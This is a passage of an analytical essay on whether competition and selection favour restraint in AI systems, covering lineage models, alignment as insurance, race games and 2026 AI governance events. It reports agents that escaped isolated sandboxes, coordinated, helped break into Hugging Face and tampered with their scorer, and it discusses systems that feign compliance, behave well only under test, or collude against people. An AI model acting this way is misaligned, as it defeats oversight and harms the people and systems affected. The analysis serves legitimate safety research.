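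Hendrycks accepts much of this. He says the most promising mechanisms are incentives, consciences and "reverse-dominance hierarchies", in which cooperators band together against anyone who exploits them. His proposed institutions include human regulators and coalitions of AIs that would keep other AIs in check.

His worry about favouritism does apply to those coalitions. If selection had made copies of a model favour each other, a copy that a developer used to monitor another might let violations pass. A human inspector or a cap built into the hardware wouldn't have that weakness.

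### Copies that share a fate

Selection can also favour some restraint because copies of an AI system succeed or fail together. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same kind of two-action model that Lo and Zhao used to compare speeds of adaptation. Each copy either finishes its task or obeys a rule that stands in the way. For example, an assistant asked for a sensitive document can send it or withhold it. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80 per cent of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20 per cent. Every copy in a lineage faces the same conditions, so when obeying the rule is rewarded, every copy that pursued the task leaves no successors.

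Suppose each rewarded copy leaves two copies. A lineage that always pursues the task doubles every generation until the environment first rewards conduct, and then it dies out. This happens after five generations on average, and the lineage has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of a lineage's copies pursue the task and 20 per cent obey the rule. In a task generation the lineage grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and in a conduct generation it shrinks to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of its size. Its long-run growth factor is

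$$1.6^{0.8} \times 0.4^{0.2} \approx 1.21$$

or about 21 per cent a generation. If four generations out of five reward the task, 1,000 copies become about 2,600. Yet each copy has only a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent chance of a reward, compared with 80 per cent for a copy that always pursues the task. Someone who compared individual copies would pick the wrong lineage.

No other mixture grows as fast. A lineage that splits its copies equally stays the same size. One with 90 per cent of its copies on the task grows by about 16 per cent a generation, but one with 99 per cent shrinks by about 21 per cent, because so few copies survive each conduct generation. The best mixture matches how often the environment rewards each action, as in Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation. A gambler can use the same rule to divide money among the possible outcomes of repeated bets.

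This is a real reason for selection to favour some restraint, though perhaps less than one would hope. In the fastest-growing lineage, four copies out of five still break the rule. If the environment rewarded obedience in only one generation in a thousand, the best lineage would have one obedient copy in a thousand. Selection favours complete obedience only where people never reward breaking the rule.

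The unrestrained lineage also grows faster until a disaster occurs. After four task generations in a row, which happen about 41 per cent of the time, it has grown 16-fold and the mixed lineage only 6.6-fold. In the model, the mixed lineage can survive until the unrestrained one dies out, but a real developer might run out of money first.

The result depends heavily on every copy facing the same conditions. If each copy served a different customer with independent demands, a large lineage would have some successful copies in every generation. Always pursuing the task would then be best, because it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If there is an even chance in each generation that all copies face the same conditions, the lineage does best when 88 per cent of its copies pursue the task.

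This result also depends on unrewarded copies leaving no descendants. If half of them survive instead, the lineage that always pursues the task grows fastest, at about 52 per cent a generation, although its conduct is no better than before. A bad generation now only halves the lineage, and the good generations more than make up for the loss.

Copies of an AI system can realistically share the same penalty, but that penalty usually won't eliminate everything the developer runs. Because of mistakes by a few cars, Waymo's whole fleet lost access to California's freeways, though it kept driving on city streets. OpenAI withdrew every copy of the flattering version of GPT-4o but kept ChatGPT running. Penalties like these affect all copies at once but leave the developer with much of its business, so they may be too mild for selection to favour restraint as insurance against them.

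### When training rewards only the task

Developers often train agents in a sandbox where an automatic scorer checks only whether they finished the task. Every generation there is rewarded for finishing the task, so a lineage that always pursues it grows fastest, and a lineage in which some copies stop to obey a rule grows more slowly. When the fastest-growing lineage later works for people, it dies out the first time they reward conduct instead of task completion. An agent's success in training is therefore poor evidence that it will behave well afterwards.

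Brennan and colleagues compare this with an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company had given roughly 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks, each in its own isolated environment. The agents found a software registry that all of them could reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face. An outside investigation found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the scoring system, although some agents refused to join in. The incident fits the model, but Brennan and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

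An agent can also learn good conduct from experience and then lose it. Brennan and colleagues model one that keeps count of how often people reward each action, a process they call socialization. Suppose that it has met a situation *H* times, and people rewarded good conduct every time. It then meets the same situation *n* times in a sandbox that rewards the task. If it started with no leaning either way, the share of its copies that break the rule is

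$$\frac{1+n}{2+H+n}$$

After 100 lessons in good conduct, it takes another 100 in the sandbox before half the copies break the rule, but an inspector who checked one copy after each sandbox lesson would probably see a violation within the first 12. After 1,000 lessons in good conduct, those figures rise to 1,000 and 37. Long experience therefore protects an agent's general disposition much better than it prevents individual violations. An agent that gives most weight to recent events has little protection of either kind. If each event moves it a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, about half the copies break the rule after seven sandbox lessons, however much earlier experience they had.

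Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks, which they gave about 139 human lessons in each situation and then trained on task completion alone. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rules 12 per cent of the time after 21 sandbox lessons per situation. Networks of the same kind that learned only from the newest example broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four. Language models are vastly larger and trained differently, so the numbers won't carry over. But the result suggests that a developer could protect restraints by keeping old safety examples in later training, even if that training is mainly about performance.

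A designer could give the agent fixed weights for the task and for good conduct instead of relying on experience. But if the task's value has any weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh good conduct. An assistant with such weights would normally refuse to share a confidential document but would send it if the request were urgent enough.

A hard prohibition avoids this problem, and selection can favour it strongly if a single violation ends the whole deployment. Suppose people never reward a task and the agent meets it 139 times. A copy that starts with no leaning either way has less than a 1 per cent chance of never breaking the rule. A very strong initial leaning towards obedience raises this to 98.6 per cent, but if 100 copies with that leaning run at once, the chance that none of them ever breaks the rule is only about 25 per cent. With a prohibition, the deployment is certain to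 survive.

However, a mistaken prohibition can wipe out a lineage. If people actually reward the task 5 per cent of the time, a lineage that never pursues it dies out after 20 encounters on average. This danger, too, depends on refusals being fatal. If a copy that refuses a rewarded task still keeps some of its successors, always refusing may be the best policy even though people occasionally reward the task. Strict limits are therefore easier to sustain when customers only complain about an unnecessary refusal than when they immediately switch to another agent.

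### Alignment as insurance

The lineages in *Alignment by Socialization* benefit from restraint because it spreads their risk. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao examine another possible benefit, that people may rescue systems that have helped them. They call an AI instance aligned if it uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, and self-directed if it uses them all to make more copies. Alignment in this sense slows a lineage's spread, much as a cap on copying would.

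For alignment to survive, the aligned lineage has to receive something its rivals don't. Helping people in general isn't enough. If aligned systems make people richer, and people then buy more computers for every AI system, self-directed lineages benefit without contributing.

Alignment can help a lineage of AI systems recover from a disaster. Copies in a lineage share model weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single fault or shortage can stop all of them. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, alignment improves a lineage's chance of being restored, although it slows growth in normal times.

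Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in each generation, *c* the fraction of normal growth that alignment gives up, and *s* the accuracy with which people direct their help, so that they restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *h* be the lineage's own capacity for repair as a fraction of what people provide. If people help only after disasters, the aligned share of the fastest-growing lineage is

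$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2s-1} - \frac{(1-p)h}{2s-1}$$

with zero in place of any negative result and 1 in place of anything larger. The opening term is the value of the insurance. The next subtracts what self-directed instances get when people help them by mistake, and the last subtracts what the lineage can do for itself.

Suppose disasters strike in one generation out of 50 and alignment reduces normal growth by 10 per cent. Even if people never make a mistake and the lineage can't repair itself, selection favours alignment in only 20 per cent of instances. If people are right 95 per cent of the time, the share falls to about 15 per cent. If the lineage can also do a tenth as much repair as people can, the share falls to about 4 per cent.

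Alignment disappears completely if people don't direct their help accurately enough. In this example, they have to be right more than about 86 per cent of the time, even if the lineage depends on them for every repair. However accurate people are, no alignment survives once the lineage's own repair capacity reaches about 20 per cent of what they provide, so alignment can disappear long before AI systems are independent of people.

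Rewards in normal times work much better. If an instance that people choose to reward gains extra growth equal to a fraction *B* of its normal growth, selection favours complete alignment when

$$(2s-1)B \ge c$$

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards in place of relatedness. If alignment reduces growth by 10 per cent and people reward the right systems nine times out of ten, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough to offset the loss. This is essentially the break-even condition for developers, with an allowance for rewards that go to the wrong systems. Customers may therefore do more for restraint by reliably paying a little more for restrained agents than by rewarding them only after a disaster.

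### How the insurance lapses

A lineage can become self-sufficient by investing in its own backups. Whether selection favours this over alignment depends on how much repair each provides per unit of growth given up. If people are right 95 per cent of the time and alignment gives up a tenth of normal growth, each unit given up for alignment brings nine times as much extra repair as people provide to one instance. Once backups bring more than this per unit, selection eliminates alignment altogether instead of reducing it gradually.

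Selection can also stop favouring alignment without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair, a larger AI population means less help for each instance, while each instance's ability to repair itself stays the same. The ratio *h* therefore rises until alignment is no longer an advantage. If AI can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears for good. If it can't, disasters keep shrinking the population, and alignment may return when help is plentiful again.

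People may also become less willing to find out which systems are really helpful before helping them. Checking takes time, and the good behaviour it encourages can also benefit people who did no checking. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check and people who don't are hereditary types. When both types benefit equally, the checkers have fewer descendants because of the effort they spend, and checking dies out. Systems that depend entirely on people then no longer benefit from being aligned.

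Checking can survive if checkers keep part of the benefit, but only above a critical mass of checkers. With too few, overall accuracy stays below the threshold at which AI systems become more aligned, so the checkers gain nothing. Above the critical mass, more checking brings more alignment, which makes checking more worthwhile.

People can change their buying habits quickly, so the hereditary part shouldn't be taken literally. But the incentive to leave checking to others doesn't depend on heredity. A company that pays for a thorough audit of its AI agent helps every other customer of the same developer, and a competitor can read the published results for free. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complicated than their two types, and institutions can solve this problem by making everyone contribute.

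Even when selection favours some alignment, it may not favour enough to protect people. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity harms it, so people need the aligned share to stay above a threshold. In one simulation the threshold was 32 per cent, but selection led to an aligned share of only 20 per cent. The human population declined. These AI systems couldn't recover from disasters without human help, however, so their population collapsed and people recovered. AI systems that can repair themselves don't depend on people in this way. When Lo and Zhao simulated such systems, also changing the accuracy of human help, the outcome depended on chance. Alignment rose above the threshold within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point. Early disasters slowed the AI population's growth and gave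 people time to build up their capacity to help.

The direction of each effect in Lo and Zhao's model is more believable than its size. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of *p*, *s* or *h* for real AI systems. In their model, selection directly shapes each lineage's behaviour, but in practice developers decide much of it.

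### When penalties backfire

Like the honeybee police, people can also stop unrestrained systems from spreading instead of rewarding restrained ones. If evaluators judge perfectly, a penalty works if it reduces growth by more than compliance does. But real evaluators make mistakes, and Lo and Zhao show that a penalty can then be too strong as well as too weak.

Suppose that complying with people's wishes reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to comply reduces it by 15 per cent, and spreading through channels that people don't control reduces it by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten, except that they never catch the pretenders. Any system they judge to be self-directed loses a share of its growth as a penalty. Genuinely compliant systems then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, openly self-directed systems grow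 faster, even though evaluators catch nine in ten of them. Above it, pretenders grow faster than compliant systems, because evaluators mistakenly penalise one in ten of the compliant ones.

Better evaluation widens the range of penalties that work. With these numbers, if evaluators misjudged fewer than about one honest system in 18, no penalty would be too strong. Making pretence more difficult would also help, because compliance loses to pretence only while pretending is about as easy as complying. A regulator who sees violations continue would do more good by improving inspections than by increasing the fine.

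Enforcement also has to continue. Suppose it ends, people go on supporting all AI systems alike, and alignment lowers a lineage's growth factor by 5 per cent in each cycle. After 50 cycles, or 25 years at six months a cycle, an aligned lineage's size relative to a self-directed one will have fallen to about 8 per cent of what it was. Even if enforcement had driven every self-directed lineage to extinction, a new one could appear whenever somebody built it or loosened an existing system's limits.

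### Where restraint wins and where it stops winning

Selection favours restraint when enough of its benefit returns to the lineage or developer that bears its disadvantages. Customers can recognise restrained systems and pay for them, or people can restore those systems first after a failure. Restrained systems can also benefit by avoiding punishment, provided that inspectors seldom punish the innocent. A strict prohibition does best when one violation would get every copy shut down and the designer is right that people never want the forbidden act.

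Selection stops favouring restraint when unrestrained rivals benefit from it equally, or when systems can get the same benefit by only appearing restrained. It also stops favouring restraint if failures are rare or mild enough for a careless lineage to recover from them, or if training rewards only finished tasks. Once AI systems can maintain and copy themselves, they gain little from people's help, though enforcement could still work as long as people controlled the hardware.

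Self-sufficiency isn't yet the main obstacle to selection for restraint, because AI systems still depend on people for chips and electricity. It is more doubtful that people can recognise restraint well, especially when a limit matters only in an emergency and mostly protects strangers. Selection can favour such a limit only if somebody pays for inspections that no single customer has enough reason to buy.

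## Race models and rules that bind every developer

Companies, unlike bacteria, can anticipate what their rivals will do. If a developer's managers expect a competitor to skip its safety tests and release a model sooner, they may skip their own tests before losing any customers. Restraint then declines even though selection hasn't eliminated any developers. How far it declines depends largely on the argument's fourth premise, that unrestrained rivals exist and nobody can hold them to the same limits.

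Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, often treat such a race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view to dispute it. In the dilemma, two countries can each race towards AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or go slowly. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

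A rule that binds both countries removes the outcomes in which one races and the other slows down. That leaves racing together or slowing down together, and the countries agree about which is better. Something similar can happen without a rule if each country expects the other to follow its example. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner gains, so racing may not be in a country's interest.

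### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

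Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them have chosen the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Nobody has a reason to change when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

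$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half.

All the teams cut safety equally, so the most capable team wins, just as it would have if nobody had cut safety. Because the teams don't differ in restraint, the whole decline in safety comes from teams loosening their own restraints.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so a win would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore stays out as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses that level. With a lead of 0.3, the leader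 chooses a safety level of 30 per cent if enmity is 1 and 60 per cent if it is 0.5.

The table gives the percentage chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means capability can matter up to twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
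| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

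Knowledge is dangerous in this model because some teams learn from it that they have a particular reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, since the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now see independent rankings of each other's products, which puts them nearer the right-hand side of the table.

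The model describes one race with one prize, so it suits a contest for a decisive breakthrough better than a market with a new release every few months. It also assumes that a team can always go faster by reducing safety. The small gap between Anthropic's restrained and less restrained models suggests that removing some limits adds little speed.

### When developers copy the winner

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best choice. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), simulated developers instead imitate whoever is doing better, as Alchian's firms do. In each round, a careful developer pays for precautions and advances one step, while a careless one skips them and advances *v* steps, for example 1.5. The developers share a modest market benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. But a developer that is always careless has a probability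 *p* of a setback that destroys all its earnings, and one that is careless half the time has half that risk.

In a population of 100 developers, some are always careful, some never are, and some are conditionally careful, meaning they start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. Developers compare earnings and tend to adopt the more successful strategy.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market benefits. Count a careful developer's progress towards the whole prize as 1 per round. Two careful developers share the prize and get 1/2 each. Two careless ones also share it, but sooner and at some risk, so each gets *v*(1 − *p*)/2. If a careless developer meets a careful one, it gets *v*(1 − *p*) and the careful one gets nothing. Developers as a group therefore do better by being careful when

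$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

But careful behaviour tends to spread only if it earns more against an even mix of both types, which requires

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers become careful without any regulation. Below 33 per cent, carelessness spreads and leaves developers better off. Between the thresholds, they would all do better by being careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. For example, at a risk of 60 per cent, two careful developers get 0.5 each and two careless ones get 0.3 each, but a careless developer facing a careful one gets 0.6.

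Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should enforce safety in the middle range and could do harm below it. The payoffs also suggest that above a risk of about 67 per cent, good behaviour could persist for some time after a rule ended, because a lone careless developer earns less than careful developers earn from each other. Below that, the first developer to become careless would profit and others would copy it, so the rule would have to stay in place.

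A small fine won't deter developers in a short race. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds, so each round of progress is worth 100, while the market benefit per round is 4. If inspectors catch a developer, it loses that round's market benefit but stays on course for the prize. Monitoring matters much more in a long race, where the prize is remote and developers depend on the market benefit.

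Under the model, less regulation can be better in a long race, because careful behaviour may spread even when the risk of a setback is low and everyone would earn more by moving faster. In a short race, adding developers widens the range of risk levels at which they need regulation, until no level of risk makes them careful without it. This happens because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who cuts corners and wins.

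These recommendations are based on a measure of social welfare that includes only the developers' earnings. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the setback among the developers, which left the short-race results unchanged. Neither version of the model includes harm to people outside the race. If a carelessly developed product harms them, a regulator may have good reason to intervene at risks well below 33 per cent.

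### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game online in pairs. The unsafe option moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more in every round. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units but could lose everything. The probability of that loss depended on how often they had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

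Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. A player's taste for gambling, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict unsafe choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafely.

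The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safely, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to the unsafe option, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The estimate changed sign for players who had just played unsafely. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that one move may not have caused the next.

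Still, the importance of the opponent's last move suggests that proof of a rival's restraint could encourage restraint more than a heavier penalty would. Language models may behave differently from people here. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models in the same race adopted more extreme policies than people did and varied less.

### Whether rivals can restrain each other

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask what would make such a pause possible.

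In their model, two companies keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Every advance risks a disaster that would end both businesses, and the risk usually grows as the technology improves. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, the race ends by a definite point, although competition makes the technology more dangerous before it does. In one example, a company whose rival had made no progress would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, while two companies level with each other might go as far as 3.5.

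If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each thinks the other is too likely to be the kind of company that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster news can at first make matters worse, because a company may wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets companies slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the companies' top speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of it. If profits grow at a rate *G* when both race, they grow at *gG* when both keep pace with safety research. With a constant risk λ per year, both companies do better by keeping pace if

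$$\lambda \ge (1-g)\,G$$

Suppose profits would grow by 20 per cent a year in a race, and safety research moves at half the speed of the race. Slowing to the pace of safety research then gives up 10 points of growth, so it is worthwhile only if racing brings a disaster risk of at least 10 per cent a year. If the risk is 5 per cent, both companies would rather race. But they count only their own lost profits, and the public might find that risk intolerable.

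When the risk is high enough, two companies can both hold back without any law, partly because each knows that if it races, the other will too. At intermediate risks, either restraint or racing can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

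Information therefore has opposite effects in these models and in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that paper, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. The companies Fudenberg and Koh model can respond to what they see. Publishing developers' capabilities is more likely to help if the developers can also slow down together and punish any developer that cheats.

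Reducing the number of competitors may also help. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can each improve outcomes in some circumstances.

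Another approach is to make winning less important. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, indifference to the risk imposed on others, and the contest for the prize. The Windfall Clause, discussed in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), is a proposal for developers to share extraordinary profits widely. Sharing profits would weaken the contest, much as lower enmity does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but would not change impatience.

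Countries may also gain less from racing than they suppose. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a country that races while its rival observes a moratorium lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85 and multiplies its odds of winning by

$$e^{0.15/\sigma}$$

where σ measures how unpredictable the technology is. If the countries start level and σ is 0.15, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent. If σ is 1.5, it raises the chance only to about 52 per cent, which may not be worth the danger.

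Most of these models have only two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its two competitors are identical and that real races may include companies and smaller states. An agreement between two leading developers can fail when a third catches up.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Restrained systems might not need a rule if they could copy whatever makes unrestrained ones successful. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano named this idea after a proof about certain board games. In a game where an extra move never hurts, the player who goes second can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

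Christiano assumes that something similar holds for influence over the long-term future. If an AI with bad aims has a good plan for gaining money and computers, an AI that serves people can follow a matching plan and let them decide later how to use what it gains. People who started with 99 per cent of the world's resources could then expect to keep roughly that share of influence, even if some AI systems behaved badly.

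One commenter objected that an AI that follows its users' wishes will also follow their mistaken ones, and will lose to a system that plans better than the users do. People may also care little about the distant future, or hand their resources to a dangerous AI because doing so seems sensible at the time. Christiano replied that the AI should follow what its users would want on reflection, which includes staying in control and gaining resources they can use flexibly. He accepted that systems that care more about the long term might get a one-time advantage.

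Some strategies may also be impossible to copy. An AI that doesn't need breathable air could threaten to poison the atmosphere, but people couldn't credibly make the same threat back.

The strategy-stealing assumption is more useful for systems with good aims than for systems with limits on what they can do. If an unrestrained agent wins customers through better planning, a restrained one can plan the same way. But if it wins by harvesting personal data without consent, an agent with a rule against doing so can't copy it. A cap on computing power causes the same problem when the successful strategy needs more computation than the cap allows. Strategy-stealing therefore weakens the evolutionary argument most where a limit rules out few of the strategies that work.

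### Hendrycks's remedies

Some of the remedies Hendrycks proposes work inside a single AI system. Developers could give it an artificial conscience, a separate module that screens its possible actions and removes the immoral ones. They could also have it simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote. Theories that people think are more likely to be true would get more delegates. Inspecting a system's internal workings might reveal deception that tests miss.

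Hendrycks admits that any of these internal constraints could fail. A system may behave well only while being tested, like the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests. It may also mistakenly assess a dangerous plan as safe, so a check on its honesty would find nothing. Hendrycks expects selection to work against any internal constraint and recommends using several imperfect ones together. But even a conscience that worked perfectly wouldn't refute the fourth premise, because competitors wouldn't have to install one.

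To deal with competitors, Hendrycks proposes a coalition of AIs that would police other AIs with people's help. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The coalition would work only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. Its members might also collude against people. To prevent that, the coalition would have to depend on people in some way, but Hendrycks expects selection to erode that dependence.

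The coalition would have to form early. As a rough illustration, suppose that strength is proportional to market share, all the restrained systems join, and all the unrestrained ones oppose it. If unrestrained systems have an advantage of 20 per cent per six-month cycle, the restrained share falls from 90 to 50 per cent in about six years, after which the coalition would be the weaker side.

Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, by approving new designs before they enter service. US deaths in commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years. But many aviation rules followed fatal crashes, and he thinks AI rules can't wait for disasters. He warns that laws achieve little when nobody enforces them or when the enforcers break them. For rivalry between countries, he points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological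 weapons, which reduced the dangers without ending them.

### What binds developers in late 2026

The historian Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* on 2 June that nobody was meaningfully regulating either the race between AI companies or the one between the United States and China. He saw only financial and physical constraints. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

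An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

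The government can therefore stop an American developer, which is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can. It hasn't yet shown that it will hold all of them to the same limit. The order put only Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its competitors could go on selling their models while its own were off the market. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were keeping the framework's details secret. A developer that can't see what the government asks of its rivals has less reason to trust that they are holding back. A check before release also doesn't slow a company's training or its internal use of a model.

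Export controls on chips bind Chinese developers but not American ones. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, an American developer in the lead could use a wider lead over its closest competitor to take more safety precautions, but the controls would widen that lead only if the competitor were Chinese.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but it isn't strictly binding. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Shared warnings could still help developers notice a dangerous rival sooner.

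Talks between the United States and China have produced channels of communication but no limits on AI that either side could verify. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both countries keep the promise, it covers only military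 decisions, so commercial developers would still be free to race.

Competition law makes it hard for developers to bind each other to rules. In September, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

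On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

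The subscribers' argument makes economic sense, because an agreement to release models more slowly restricts supply whatever its purpose. Customers might pay more for older products, and new companies might find it harder to catch up. But the threat of a lawsuit also discourages promises that could let careful developers trust each other. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety talks are lawful, but it couldn't make an unwilling competitor join them. A law that set the same limit for every developer could bind unwilling competitors without requiring developers to agree on anything, but it would apply to foreign rivals only if their own governments adopted it or if they wanted to sell in a country that had.

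## What developers have done when rivals pressed them

If the argument is right, restrained developers will either lose ground to their rivals or loosen their limits when no rule binds every developer. Anthropic loosened its limits in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, and it gave competition as a reason. But that November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for any competitor to agree.

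### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic had made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023 for managing catastrophic risks. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

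Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause is similarly meant to hold when the developer most wants to break it.

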